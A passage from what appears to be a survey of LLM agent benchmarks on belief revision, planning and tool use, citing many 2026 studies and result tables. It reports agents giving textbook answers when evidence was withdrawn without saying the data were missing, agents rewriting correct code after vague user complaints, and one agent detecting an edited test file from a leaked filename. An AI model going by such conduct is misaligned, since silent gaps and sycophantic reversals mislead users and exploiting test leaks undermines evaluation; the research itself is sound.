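Ríos-García and colleagues blame the models rather than the harnesses. In their statistical analysis, a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success and the harness for 1.5%. The two harnesses they tested differed mainly in how the model wrote its tool calls, so this result doesn't contradict the much larger harness effect that Wang and colleagues found across five harnesses on medical tasks. Ríos-García and colleagues also gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run. One or two steps were enough to improve results in procedural tasks. In tasks involving molecular structures, ions and synthesis planning, agents improved only when they received nearly the whole run, which suggests that a bad start wasn't their only difficulty.

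### Changing the evidence behind an answer

A trajectory records what an agent did and wrote, but doesn't show whether the evidence determined its answer. Zhang and Li point out that two agents could produce identical trajectories on one file but respond differently if the file changed. The evaluator has to change the file to tell them apart.

In October 2026 they did this for 18 multiple-choice questions about single-cell biology, taken from the benchmark BAISBench. For each question they chose in advance a statistic that determines the answer the data support. In the tendon question, it is each gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average in all other cells. They then made three edited versions of the files:

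- A null edit shuffles the order of cells and genes and renames identifiers. PECAM1 remains the supported answer.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting PECAM1.
- A reversal makes the data support another option. In the tendon file, the researchers swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so the data pointed to PAX7.

The researchers recomputed the statistic on every file to confirm that each edit had worked. Agents received the same prompt for every version and worked in a clean environment without web access. During development, one agent had discovered a swap from a file name left in a compressed file's header, so the researchers passed all files, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues.

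Null edits left 98% of the Claude agents' answers unchanged, which matches the agreement between repeated runs on the original files. Any changes in answers after the other edits should therefore be due only to the changed evidence. The table averages results over three runs per question.

| Model | Score with data | Score without data | Score after withdrawal | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
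| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 56% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 81% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 94% | 80% | 78% | 63% | 35% |

After withdrawal, the three Claude models still averaged 77% of full credit, not far below the 83% they earned with no files. The agent stated that the data could not settle the question in only 35% of these runs, and in 84% of those it gave the original answer anyway. Evidence-grounded accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent also follows the reversal and reacts to the withdrawal, either by changing its answer or by reporting the gap. The Claude models averaged 41% on this measure, compared with 95% on ordinary accuracy. The figures for single models are rough because there were only 18 questions.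 For example, the 95% interval for how often Opus 5.5 followed reversals runs from 39% to 80%.

Prior knowledge seems to explain much of this. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene name with a meaningless code. The Claude models' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, near chance, but their accuracy with data hardly changed, so they could still do the analysis. With the codes, they followed 93% of reversals, up from 58%. Results improved less when evidence was withdrawn, because agents could still check the three remaining genes, find that none fitted and choose the missing one.

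The answer format also contributed. When the researchers added the option "the provided data are insufficient", the Claude models' credit after withdrawal fell from 77% to 31%. The models never chose this option when the data were intact. Adding it barely helped with reversals, where the data do support an answer.

### When distrusting the data is reasonable

A biologist who opened a file in which PAX7 marked endothelial cells would suspect a labelling error. Bayes' rule shows that keeping the textbook answer, PECAM1, can be rational. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the marker is PECAM1 rather than PAX7, and that one file in a hundred has the two genes swapped. After the agent reads a file that gives PAX7 as the marker, its odds on PECAM1 should fall from 999 to 999 × 0.01/0.99, or about 10, which leaves it 91% sure. If it had started out 90% sure, the same file should have left it 8%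 sure.

Zhang and Li answer that most runs that kept the original answer never mentioned a conflict. Agents also followed only 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, compared with 61% of all reversals. If justified suspicion were the main reason agents kept the original answer, they should have followed nearly all of the ordinary reversals.

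The objection is still partly valid as a criticism of the measure. In another question, the researchers altered the data to move the activity of the gene RHO from the retina's rod cells to its cone cells. Claude Sonnet 5 found the gene most active in cones, judged that the column looked mislabelled and answered "rods", saying that it relied on known biology. This counts as a failure under evidence-grounded accuracy, although a scientist might want that report. The tendon question also asks which marker researchers *used*, which altered data can't change. But the objection doesn't excuse an agent that stays silent after a withdrawal, since a missing gene doesn't contradict any biology.

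### Memories that go out of date by implication

A personal assistant may form a belief and receive the evidence that overturns it months later. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios placed in long conversation histories. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't mention cycling, but the assistant should stop planning bicycle commutes.

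In half of the scenarios, both messages concern the same fact. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The rest, like the broken leg, require the assistant to work out a knock-on effect. Each scenario comes with three questions, which the researchers put to the model separately:

- A direct question asks whether the old belief still holds: does the user still commute by bicycle?
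- A loaded question assumes that it does: "Since the user rides a bike every day, can you create a maintenance plan?"
- A practical question mentions neither message: can the assistant suggest a commute for this week?

In the table, the first figure in each pair is for changes to the same fact and the second for knock-on effects.

| System | Direct | Loaded | Practical | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
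| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMem | 91% / 89% | 78% / 75% | 32% / 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro identified most of the outdated beliefs when asked about them directly, but usually answered as if they were still true when a question assumed them. The belief it stated depended on how the question was worded, much as in the coin experiments of Li and colleagues.

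LightMem is a memory system that stores and retrieves notes for a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini. It retrieved the new evidence for 77.5% of the loaded questions, but even with that evidence, 99% of the answers failed. The errors began when LightMem stored the evidence. In 60.5% of cases it retrieved the outdated note alongside the new one, but it marked only 3.3% of these old notes as needing an update. Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to decide whether each old note still holds when new evidence arrives. With the same underlying model, CUPMem raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. It did worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro on the practical questions, so marking a belief as outdated was not enough to produce good advice.

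Some scenarios require a firmer conclusion than the evidence supports. In one, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during relentless dry heat, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user has moved away. But the user could be on holiday, so it would be sensible for the assistant to ask where the user is now.

### Sources that disagree and change

*ClawArena* (Ji, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines outdated information with contradictory sources. Each of its 12 scenarios gives the agent chat histories, emails and files about a workplace situation, while the designers keep a hidden record of what really happened. In a scenario about an outage at a startup, for example, a direct message gives the downtime as four minutes, but a monitoring log records 47. New files and messages arrive between questions. The agent must decide which source to trust,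 revise earlier conclusions and apply preferences that the user has shown only through corrections.

The benchmark has 337 rounds in two formats. In 95 of them, the agent must select every correct statement from a list and loses the whole point for any mistake. In the other 242, a program checks the work in the agent's files.

| Model and harness | Selecting statements | File checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
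| GPT-5.5, OpenClaw | 75.8% | 79.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B, OpenClaw | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, OpenClaw | 57.9% | 70.7% |
| Ling-2.6, OpenClaw | 66.3% | 50.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 65.3% | 80.6% |

These scores don't show how often agents failed to revise a belief, because only 45 rounds bring new information and each format tests several abilities at once. Some agents had the facts right but failed file checks because they broke a strict rule about timestamps or field names. The case studies by Ji and colleagues are more informative about revision. Agents handled updates reliably when the new material extended what they already knew, but failed when they had to reinterpret an earlier claim, for instance by recognizing that a restitution was only partial. The kind of update mattered more than the number of updates. The updates arrive openly as messages and files, whereas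 tests of adaptation may change an environment's rules without telling the agent.

### When a tool's result should change an answer

Most of the failures so far involve agents that hold on to a belief too firmly, but agents also give up correct beliefs after using a tool. *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that three models (9 to 30 billion parameters) gave with and without access to Python and Wikipedia. One question asked for the number of ways to choose 82 items from 85. The right option stated that both 98,770 and the equivalent formula C(85,3) were correct, and without tools one model gave it a probability of 0.99. With tools, Python confirmed both, but the model switched to an option listing only the number, because a single value seemed more direct, and gave that option a probability of 0.99.

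The researchers describe such a change with log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that the answer is right. If *η* is the model's log-odds before using the tool, *ν* the log-odds that the tool's evidence supports, and *λ* the authority that the model gives the tool, between 0 and 1, then the new log-odds are

*ρ* = (1 − *λ*)*η* + *λν*

Suppose the evidence supports the right answer with probability 0.6 and *λ* is 0.5. A model that initially gave the right answer a probability of 0.3 rises to 0.44, but one that began at 0.95 falls to 0.84. The researchers derive from this formula that a tool should be given no weight when the model's own log-odds are at least as high as the log-odds it can expect from the tool.

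The formula treats the tool as a rival opinion, so a weaker opinion always weakens a stronger one. Under Bayesian updating, independent evidence that favours the right answer by odds of 1.5 to 1 should instead raise a probability of 0.95 to 0.97. The formula is therefore better as a description of how these models behave than as a rule for how they should.

In the main experiment, which used Qwen3-Coder-30B, tools raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 22.7 points when the model's prior support for that answer was no stronger than the tool's estimated support. In these cases, 0.5% of answers went from right to wrong. When its prior support was stronger, the probability fell by an average of 11.3 points, and 15.2% of answers went from right to wrong.

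Part of that contrast is unavoidable, since a model that starts near certainty has little room to become more confident. Zhao and colleagues tested this by shuffling the changes among questions of similar difficulty from the same dataset. After shuffling, the probability of the right answer still fell from above 50% to below it in 10.2% of the strong-prior cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data. About two thirds of the drops would therefore have occurred without any special link between strong beliefs and harmful revisions.

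The researchers then took misleading clues from cases where a tool had caused harm and presented each clue in different ways, without running any tool. Averaged over the three models, the clue overturned a correct answer 50% of the time when presented as a tool result, 44% as plain context and 69% as part of a reflection. A warning that limited the clue's authority reduced the rate for tool results to 19%. These rates come from cases that had already gone wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often clues mislead models in general. But the wording of each clue stayed the same, so its presentation must have affected how much weight the models gave it.

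### Recording the evidence before hearing criticism

An agent must also decide how much authority to give a user's complaint. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, gives the example of an agent whose code passes all 153 tests. The user complains without naming anything that fails, and the agent rewrites the code and breaks three tests. To prevent this, Bui has the agent write a private record before it reads the user's reply, listing its main claims about the work, the checks behind each claim and its confidence in each. If the complaint is vague and the recorded confidence is at least 0.5, the agent keeps the work and asks what failed. If the complaint is specific, the agent tests it, or fixes the problem directly where its confidence was low.

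Bui, who works at Google, tested five Gemini models. The table shows how often three of them spoiled correct work after mistaken criticism, first without the record and then with it.

| Work under review | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4.0 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code patches (SWE-Together) | 28.4% → 0% | 12.7% → 0% | 8.9% → 0% |
| Open-ended answers (SycEval) | 17.3% → 8.3% | 12.9% → 6.4% | 8.5% → 3.6% |
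| Professional reports (Agents' Last Exam) | 93.3% → 6.7% | 26.7% → 0% | 0% → 6.7% |

When agents wrote the same record after reading the complaint rather than before, they recovered very little of the improvement. Without a record, a bare complaint lowered their confidence equally in correct and incorrect work, so they were not using their earlier checks to distinguish between them. The newest model, Argon, had less to gain. Its pass rate after review fell from 95% to 90% on the reports, but there were only 20, so the difference was one report.

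An agent could avoid every false reversal by ignoring all criticism, so Bui also measures how often agents fix real mistakes. Telling agents to be more stubborn protected correct work only by making them reject valid hints. The record did better, though not always. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, it raised Flash-Lite's accuracy after review from 27.6% to 44.1%. Accuracy for 3.8 Flash stayed at 58.8% even though false reversals fell from 20% to 6.2%, which suggests this model also missed some valid corrections.

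Writing a record too early can also commit an agent to an unfinished draft, so for coding sessions with several rounds of feedback, Bui had agents write a record only when they were less than 0.9 confident that the work was complete and verified. These agents fixed more real bugs than agents that never wrote one.

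## Planning: choosing actions before and during a task

An agent that has read the evidence correctly still has to plan, which means choosing a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. It can plan everything before it starts, or it can take a few steps, look at the results and replan, changing the remaining steps after a failure or a newly learned constraint. Some benchmarks give the model a puzzle with exact rules and every relevant fact. Others give it a request, such as arranging a holiday, for which it has to look up the facts and may discover a constraint only when its plan violates it.

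### The formal planning problem

Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, define a planning problem by an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. They write each state as a set of facts. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. If an action's preconditions hold in state *s*, the next state is

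*s*′ = (*s* − facts made false) ∪ facts made true

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when the action is taken and the goal holds after the last action. Researchers write planning problems in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), so a program can check these conditions step by step for any plan.

The usual example is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand isn't holding it.

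| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up *x* | *x* on table, *x* clear, hand empty | Holding *x* | All three preconditions |
| Put down *x* | Holding *x* | *x* on table, *x* clear, hand empty | Holding *x* |
| Unstack *x* from *y* | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | Holding *x*, *y* clear | All three preconditions |
| Stack *x* on *y* | Holding *x*, *y* clear | *x* on *y*, *x* clear, hand empty | Both preconditions |

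Suppose block C sits on A, while A and B stand on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. An agent that first puts A on B will have to take it off again to move B onto C. Starting with B on C leaves A under both blocks. The following plan avoids both mistakes.

| Step | Action | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Unstack C from A | Hand holds C; A is clear |
| 2 | Put down C | All three blocks stand on the table |
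| 3 | Pick up B | Hand holds B |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B is on C |
| 5 | Pick up A | Hand holds A |
| 6 | Stack A on B | A is on B, and B is on C |

The plan is also optimal, meaning that no shorter plan exists. All three blocks have to move and each move takes two actions, so six is the minimum. Many valid plans are not optimal. In one *PlanBench* example, yellow sits on orange and red sits on blue, and the goal is to have orange on red. GPT-4 moved yellow to the table, then red to the table, then orange onto red, which took six actions. Red was already clear and could have stayed on blue, so four actions would have been enough. Both plans pass a test of "satisficing" planning, but only the shorter one passes a test of optimal planning.

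The designers rename the actions and conditions to test whether a model depends on familiar words. In their deceptive version, "pick up" becomes "attack", "put down" becomes "succumb", "unstack" becomes "feast" and "stack" becomes "overcome". A clear block has "province", a block on the table has "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", and a block that sits on another "craves" it. The problem above starts with C craving A, and the goal is for A to crave B and B to crave C. The solution is to feast C from A, succumb C, attack B, overcome B from C, attack A and overcome A from B.

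The preconditions and effects are the same in both versions, so an ordinary planning program solves them equally fast. A model that solves only the version with blocks must be getting help from the words, perhaps because it has read many descriptions of people stacking things. But failure on the renamed version doesn't prove that a model can't plan at all, because the new words have distracting meanings and a person would also make more mistakes with them.

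*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) points out that in all these problems the planner already knows every relevant fact and only has to deliberate. The shop assistant described earlier, by contrast, has to look up an order before it can decide on the later steps.

### PlanBench and the renamed blocks

*PlanBench* includes eight kinds of test, among them writing a valid plan, finding an optimal one, predicting what a plan will do and replanning after an unexpected change. The dispute over whether language models can plan has mostly concerned a set of 600 problems with three to five blocks, and a version of the same problems with deceptive names, called Mystery Blocksworld. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports how many of these problems several models solved.

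| Model | Ordinary names, no worked example | Deceptive names, one worked example | Deceptive names, no worked example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 247 | 317 |

Until September 2024, no model had solved 5% of the renamed problems. The researchers had argued that language models produce plans by "approximate retrieval", recalling text that resembles the problem rather than working out a solution. In one experiment that strongly supports this view, they gave GPT-4 a key that translated every deceptive term back into the original wording about blocks, and it still solved only 10% of the problems. If unfamiliar words had been the only obstacle, the key should have mostly removed it.

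OpenAI's o1-preview, which was trained to reason at length before answering, then solved 52.8%. This is often compared unevenly with GPT-4's 4.3%, since GPT-4 had seen a worked example and o1-preview had not. With an example, GPT-4 solved 26 problems and o1-preview solved 247; without one, they solved 1 and 317. To check whether o1-preview had succeeded only because it had seen the deceptive names in training, the researchers replaced them with new random strings. It still solved 37.3%, where earlier models had solved none. The researchers accepted that o1-preview was a different kind of system and called it an approximate reasoner.

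The remaining objections concerned reliability and cost. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which need at least 20 steps, o1-preview solved 23.6%. Of 100 impossible problems, it recognized 27 as impossible and gave a full plan that couldn't work for 54. Solving 100 problems cost about $42 with o1-preview and $1.80 with GPT-4. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 problems in about a quarter of a second each. o1-preview seemed to have a cap on how long it could reason, so its results on large problems may understate what the method could do.

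In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, the same group found a similar pattern in Logistics, where the agent delivers packages. The model solved 94% of problems with ordinary names and 52% with random ones. The group recommends pairing such a model with a program that checks each plan and sends invalid ones back. The combined system can fail to answer, but it never returns an invalid plan. This works only where someone has written down the rules that the checker applies.

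### Newer models against classical planners

Problems with five blocks are too easy for current models. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since updated with models from 2026) tests models on 360 new problems, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Because the problems are new, no model could have seen the answers in training. The largest Blocksworld problems have 477 blocks, and some plans run to more than 1,000 steps.

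Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools. The planning programs ran on a single processor core with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem. A validation program checked the models' plans, and any valid plan counted, however long. Scorpion Maidu, which had won the competition's satisficing track, was the strongest of the three planning programs.

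| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (painting patterns) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running a lift) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
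| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

This result is hard to reconcile with the claim that language models can't plan. GPT-3.5 solved none of these problems and GPT-4.1 solved 20. When the names were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, whereas GPT-4.1 solved none.

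Gemini's reasoning shows that it often recognized a domain despite the random names, for instance by noticing that the rules described pushing boxes around a grid. It did so consistently in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, and never in the other four. It lost seven problems in each group, but should have lost far more in the four it didn't recognize if its success depended on recalling known domains.

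Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over the planning programs is less secure. Gemini and Scorpion Maidu each beat the other in four domains, and Gemini's 11-problem advantage comes from large wins in Childsnack and Spanner. A different choice of domains could reverse the order, and with one attempt per problem, some of the difference may be chance. The best of the three planning programs also varied by domain. Their best results in each domain add up to 253 problems, so running all three on every problem would have solved at least that many. Combining several language models would also raise their total.

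The planning programs and the models also had unequal resources. The planning programs usually finish within seconds, while the models need clusters of specialized processors. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory to run. More time or memory might have helped the planning programs with the hardest problems, and Gemini sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens. An agent with a command line could also have written a search program or called a planner, so a test without tools may underestimate what agents built on these models can do.

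Corrêa and colleagues did not test problems with durations and quantities, or optimal planning, where they consider classical planners still far ahead. The models also received a complete and correct description of each problem, which a person asking for a holiday plan would not provide.

### Gathering facts and keeping to a budget

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, built *DeepPlanning*, a benchmark in which the agent has to find most of the facts itself. In 120 travel tasks, each with a Chinese and an English version, the agent searches for trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and sights, then writes a minute-by-minute itinerary with costs. In 120 shopping tasks, it fills a cart from a product database.

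Some constraints appear only in the data, such as a museum being closed on the chosen day or a flight having two seats left for a party of four. Others apply to the whole plan, so the agent can't satisfy them one item at a time. Suppose a coupon takes 60 yuan off any cart worth at least 300. If the cheapest suitable items cost 290 yuan, replacing one of them with an item that costs 15 yuan more raises the cart total to 305 and lowers the final price to 245.

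A language model converts each itinerary into a fixed format, and a program then scores it. The commonsense score covers eight equally weighted areas, including opening hours, travel times and arithmetic, and any mistake in an area loses all the credit for that area. The personal score is 1 if the itinerary meets every user request and 0 otherwise. An itinerary counts as fully correct only if both scores are perfect. A shopping cart counts as fully correct if it contains exactly the right products.

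In the original January 2026 results, GPT-5.2 led with an average of 44.6% of tasks fully correct across the two domains. Qwen's March 2026 *DeepPlanning* leaderboard uses a revised version of the benchmark with several new shopping tasks and corrected answers. The revision changed some shopping scores greatly. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning rose from 10.6% to 38.0%. The table gives the revised results.

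| Model | Travel: commonsense | Travel: personal | Travel: fully correct | Shopping: right products | Shopping: fully correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 85.3% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 88.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 83.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 86.9% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 58.4% | 25.1% | 0.7% | 83.4% | 54.0% |

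GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Claude Opus 4.6 on both partial travel measures but produced far fewer correct itineraries. Based on the commonsense scores, GPT-5.2 failed an average of 0.9 of the eight areas per itinerary, compared with 1.1 for Opus. GPT-5.2's mistakes must therefore have been spread over more itineraries than Opus's. A traveller would prefer mistakes to be concentrated in fewer itineraries, since a single missed train can ruin a trip.

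Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed runs by Claude Opus 4.5, 80 on travel tasks and 60 on shopping tasks. The most common faults concerned the plan as a whole, such as overlapping activities or a poor combination of coupons, with 101 in travel and 52 in shopping. The next most common were breaches of constraints that the user had not mentioned, with 86 in travel and 21 in shopping. The agent also skipped searches, particularly for travel times within a city, and sometimes copied a price wrongly after finding it.

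Reasoning before acting raised the share of fully correct itineraries by Claude Opus 4.5 from 6.7% to 22.7% and slightly reduced the number of tool calls. Searching thoroughly also seems to help, but it takes many tool calls. GPT-5.2 made about 224 per trip. The requests are synthetic, and the agent can't ask the user anything, so it has to guess where a travel agent would ask the client.

### Whole plans, next steps and faulty tools

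An agent may produce a wrong itinerary because it planned badly or because it searched badly. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to separate planning from execution by scoring plans without carrying them out. Their 4,209 cases come from 22 fields and include images and video.

| Setting | Cases | What the model receives | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
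| Whole plan | 1,109 | A request and a set of tools | A complete plan with every tool call |
| Next steps | 900 | The record of a half-finished task | The next one, two or three actions |
| Irrelevant tools | 1,500 | Two to ten extra tools that look useful | A correct plan despite the extras |
| Broken tool | 300 | An error from a tool it needs, and a substitute | A switch to the substitute |
| Unsolvable task | 400 | Contradictory demands, or missing facts, images or tools | A refusal |

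A language model judges whether each plan would work, using a reference solution as a guide but accepting other approaches. It also grades each plan from 0 to 1 and marks six kinds of error: misunderstanding the goal, stopping early or leaving something out, breaking a constraint, faulty logic, misusing a tool, and making up facts. When tools are broken or a task can't be solved, the researchers instead record how the tested model responds. The table shows five of the twelve tested models.

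| Model | Whole plans correct | Next steps correct | Switched from broken tool | Refused when facts were missing | Refused when a tool was missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 77.4% | 76.3% | 40% | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 80.1% | 78.0% | 43% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 19% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.8% | 60.2% | 77.7% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 19.5% | 57.6% | 42.3% | 39% | 30% |

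All twelve models did worse on whole plans than on next steps, and the gap persisted when Sun and colleagues used the same 300 underlying cases for both. The gap was small for the strongest models and very large for the weaker ones. GPT-5's most common error was breaking a constraint in whole plans and faulty logic in next steps, each occurring in 16% of cases.

Irrelevant tools did little harm when the model only had to choose its next steps, but when it had to write a whole plan, they reduced GPT-5's accuracy from 77% to 55% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 79% to 67%. A model that writes the entire plan at once has more opportunities to pick a wrong tool and sees no results that would alert it to the mistake.

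Qwen3-VL-235B replaced broken tools as reliably as Gemini 3 Pro, but it almost never detected that a needed tool was missing. Unlike a broken tool, a missing one produces no error message, so the model has to compare the tools the task requires with the tools it has.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether better plans lead to better results. Three models wrote plans for 200 tasks in ToolSandbox and 200 in τ²-bench, which both simulate conversations where an agent uses software. Gemini 3 Pro criticized each plan, the original model revised it, and the researchers ran both versions. On τ²-bench, the share of GPT-4o's plans that were correct rose from 35% to 65.5%, and its average reward for carrying them out rose from 0.56 to 0.63. The other two models also gained 30 to 40 percentage points in correct plans and 0.03 to 0.07 in reward.

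A large improvement in planning produced only a small improvement in execution, possibly because agents don't always follow the plans they write. Even this small improvement may overstate the benefit of planning skill, since the critic was stronger than the models it advised and may have supplied some knowledge they lacked.

### Constraints that appear only when a plan breaks them

Replanning is hardest to avoid in *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which has 307 household tasks, such as getting the wrinkles out of a suit. Each task has two kinds of hidden constraints. World constraints concern what is available ("there is no iron at home"), and user constraints concern preferences, such as a worry about tools that produce a lot of heat. At the medium level, which the main results use, a task has about 20 world constraints and 22 user constraints.

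The agent proposes a plan, and language models check it against the hidden list of constraints. A simulated user then reveals only the constraints that the plan broke. For example, an agent that suggests ironing the suit might learn that there is no iron and that the user dislikes high heat. If it next suggests a very hot hair dryer, it breaks a constraint it already knows about. If it suggests hanging the suit up and misting it with water, it may satisfy the whole list or break a constraint that has not yet been revealed.

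The attempt ends when a plan breaks no constraints, when the agent runs out of turns, or when two plans in a row break only known constraints. Three models then rate a plan that breaks no constraints from 1 to 5 on whether the tools are available, whether they would have the intended physical effect, whether the plan would achieve the goal and whether it is safe. The plan counts as a success only if it averages at least 4 on each scale.

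| Model | Plans that satisfied every constraint | Successes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 89.6% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 85.3% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 90.2% | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.0% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.2% | 34.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 83.7% | 29.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.1% | 17.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at satisfying the constraints, but most of its plans failed the quality ratings. Across all models, the weakest ratings were for achieving the goal and for physical effects. The agents tended to give up the obvious tool for something that was allowed but wouldn't work. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged above 4 on all four scales, so its success rate may depend heavily on where the researchers set the pass mark.

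Forgetting explains only part of the difficulty. When Liu and colleagues listed all the known constraints again at every turn, the share of plans that satisfied them typically rose by 5 to 15 points, but the success rate rose by less than 3 points for three of the four models they tried this with. When they also told agents which quality ratings had failed, the success rate rose by about 10 points, but the share of plans that satisfied the constraints fell by 20 to 40 points because agents broke constraints they had previously met while fixing the ratings.

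User constraints caused more failures than world constraints. A user's dislike of heat rules out many tools, which the agent has to identify, whereas a missing iron rules out only one. The format is rather artificial, since few people have 22 preferences and mention them only after they are violated. Agents also can't benefit from asking, before proposing anything, what is in the house or what the user would mind. The constraints stay the same throughout an attempt, so these tasks don't test how agents cope with an environment that changes by itself.

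### Whether formal success carries over

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 more formal problems than GPT-5, but succeeded at about half as many household tasks. The results of other models are similarly mixed.

| Model | Formal problems solved (of 360) | Travel: fully correct | Whole plans correct | Household successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | – | – | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 0.7% | 71.3% | – |
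| GPT-5 | 205 | 18.9% | 74.5% | 67.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 3.2% | 55.0% | – |

Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the best planning program on formal problems but produced almost no correct itineraries. In the original shopping results, however, the three models tested on both shopping and formal problems ranked in the same order on each, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 45.8% on shopping, GPT-5 44.2% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 30.8%. High scores on formal problems therefore don't guarantee high scores elsewhere, but four models are too few to show whether the abilities are related. The studies also used different prompts and reasoning settings, and some relied on model judges.

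We have good reasons to expect only a partial connection between travel benchmarks and classical planning. Valmeekam and colleagues describe most travel benchmarks as scheduling, which means allocating time and money, rather than planning in the classical sense. Scheduling is easier in theory because it doesn't require a search through long chains of actions that change what is possible next. In practice, the agent must also find timetables, notice when a museum is closed and judge what the traveller would accept, all of which a PDDL file specifies in advance.

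A better test would give many models the same trip to plan in several versions. The first would state the problem formally, with every price and timetable included, and the second would state the same facts in ordinary language. The third would require models to look up the facts with search tools, and the fourth would also hide some constraints until a plan broke them. A large drop in scores between the first and second versions would suggest trouble understanding the request, while a drop between the second and third would suggest trouble gathering facts.

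Even a strong correlation between scores on the versions could reflect general ability rather than planning. Researchers could test this by training one model only on formal problems, giving another the same amount of other reasoning practice, and comparing how much their itineraries improve. Xu and colleagues found this type of transfer between their two belief-revision environments, but both environments gave the model clearly organized hypotheses and evidence.

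## Tool use: calling software correctly and within rules

An agent carries out a plan mostly by calling software. Each call involves several decisions that can go wrong separately, and benchmarks differ in which decisions they score.

### Five decisions in one flight booking

τ-bench includes an airline as well as the shop described earlier. Suppose a customer asks the airline's agent for the cheapest direct flight from San Francisco to New York on 20 May, with two checked bags. The airline's policy sets the number of free bags by membership level and cabin. As in the shop, the agent must also list the details and get an explicit yes before acting. The table uses τ-bench's function names.

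| Decision | Correct choice | Possible mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to call a tool | Look up the flights | Quote a fare from memory |
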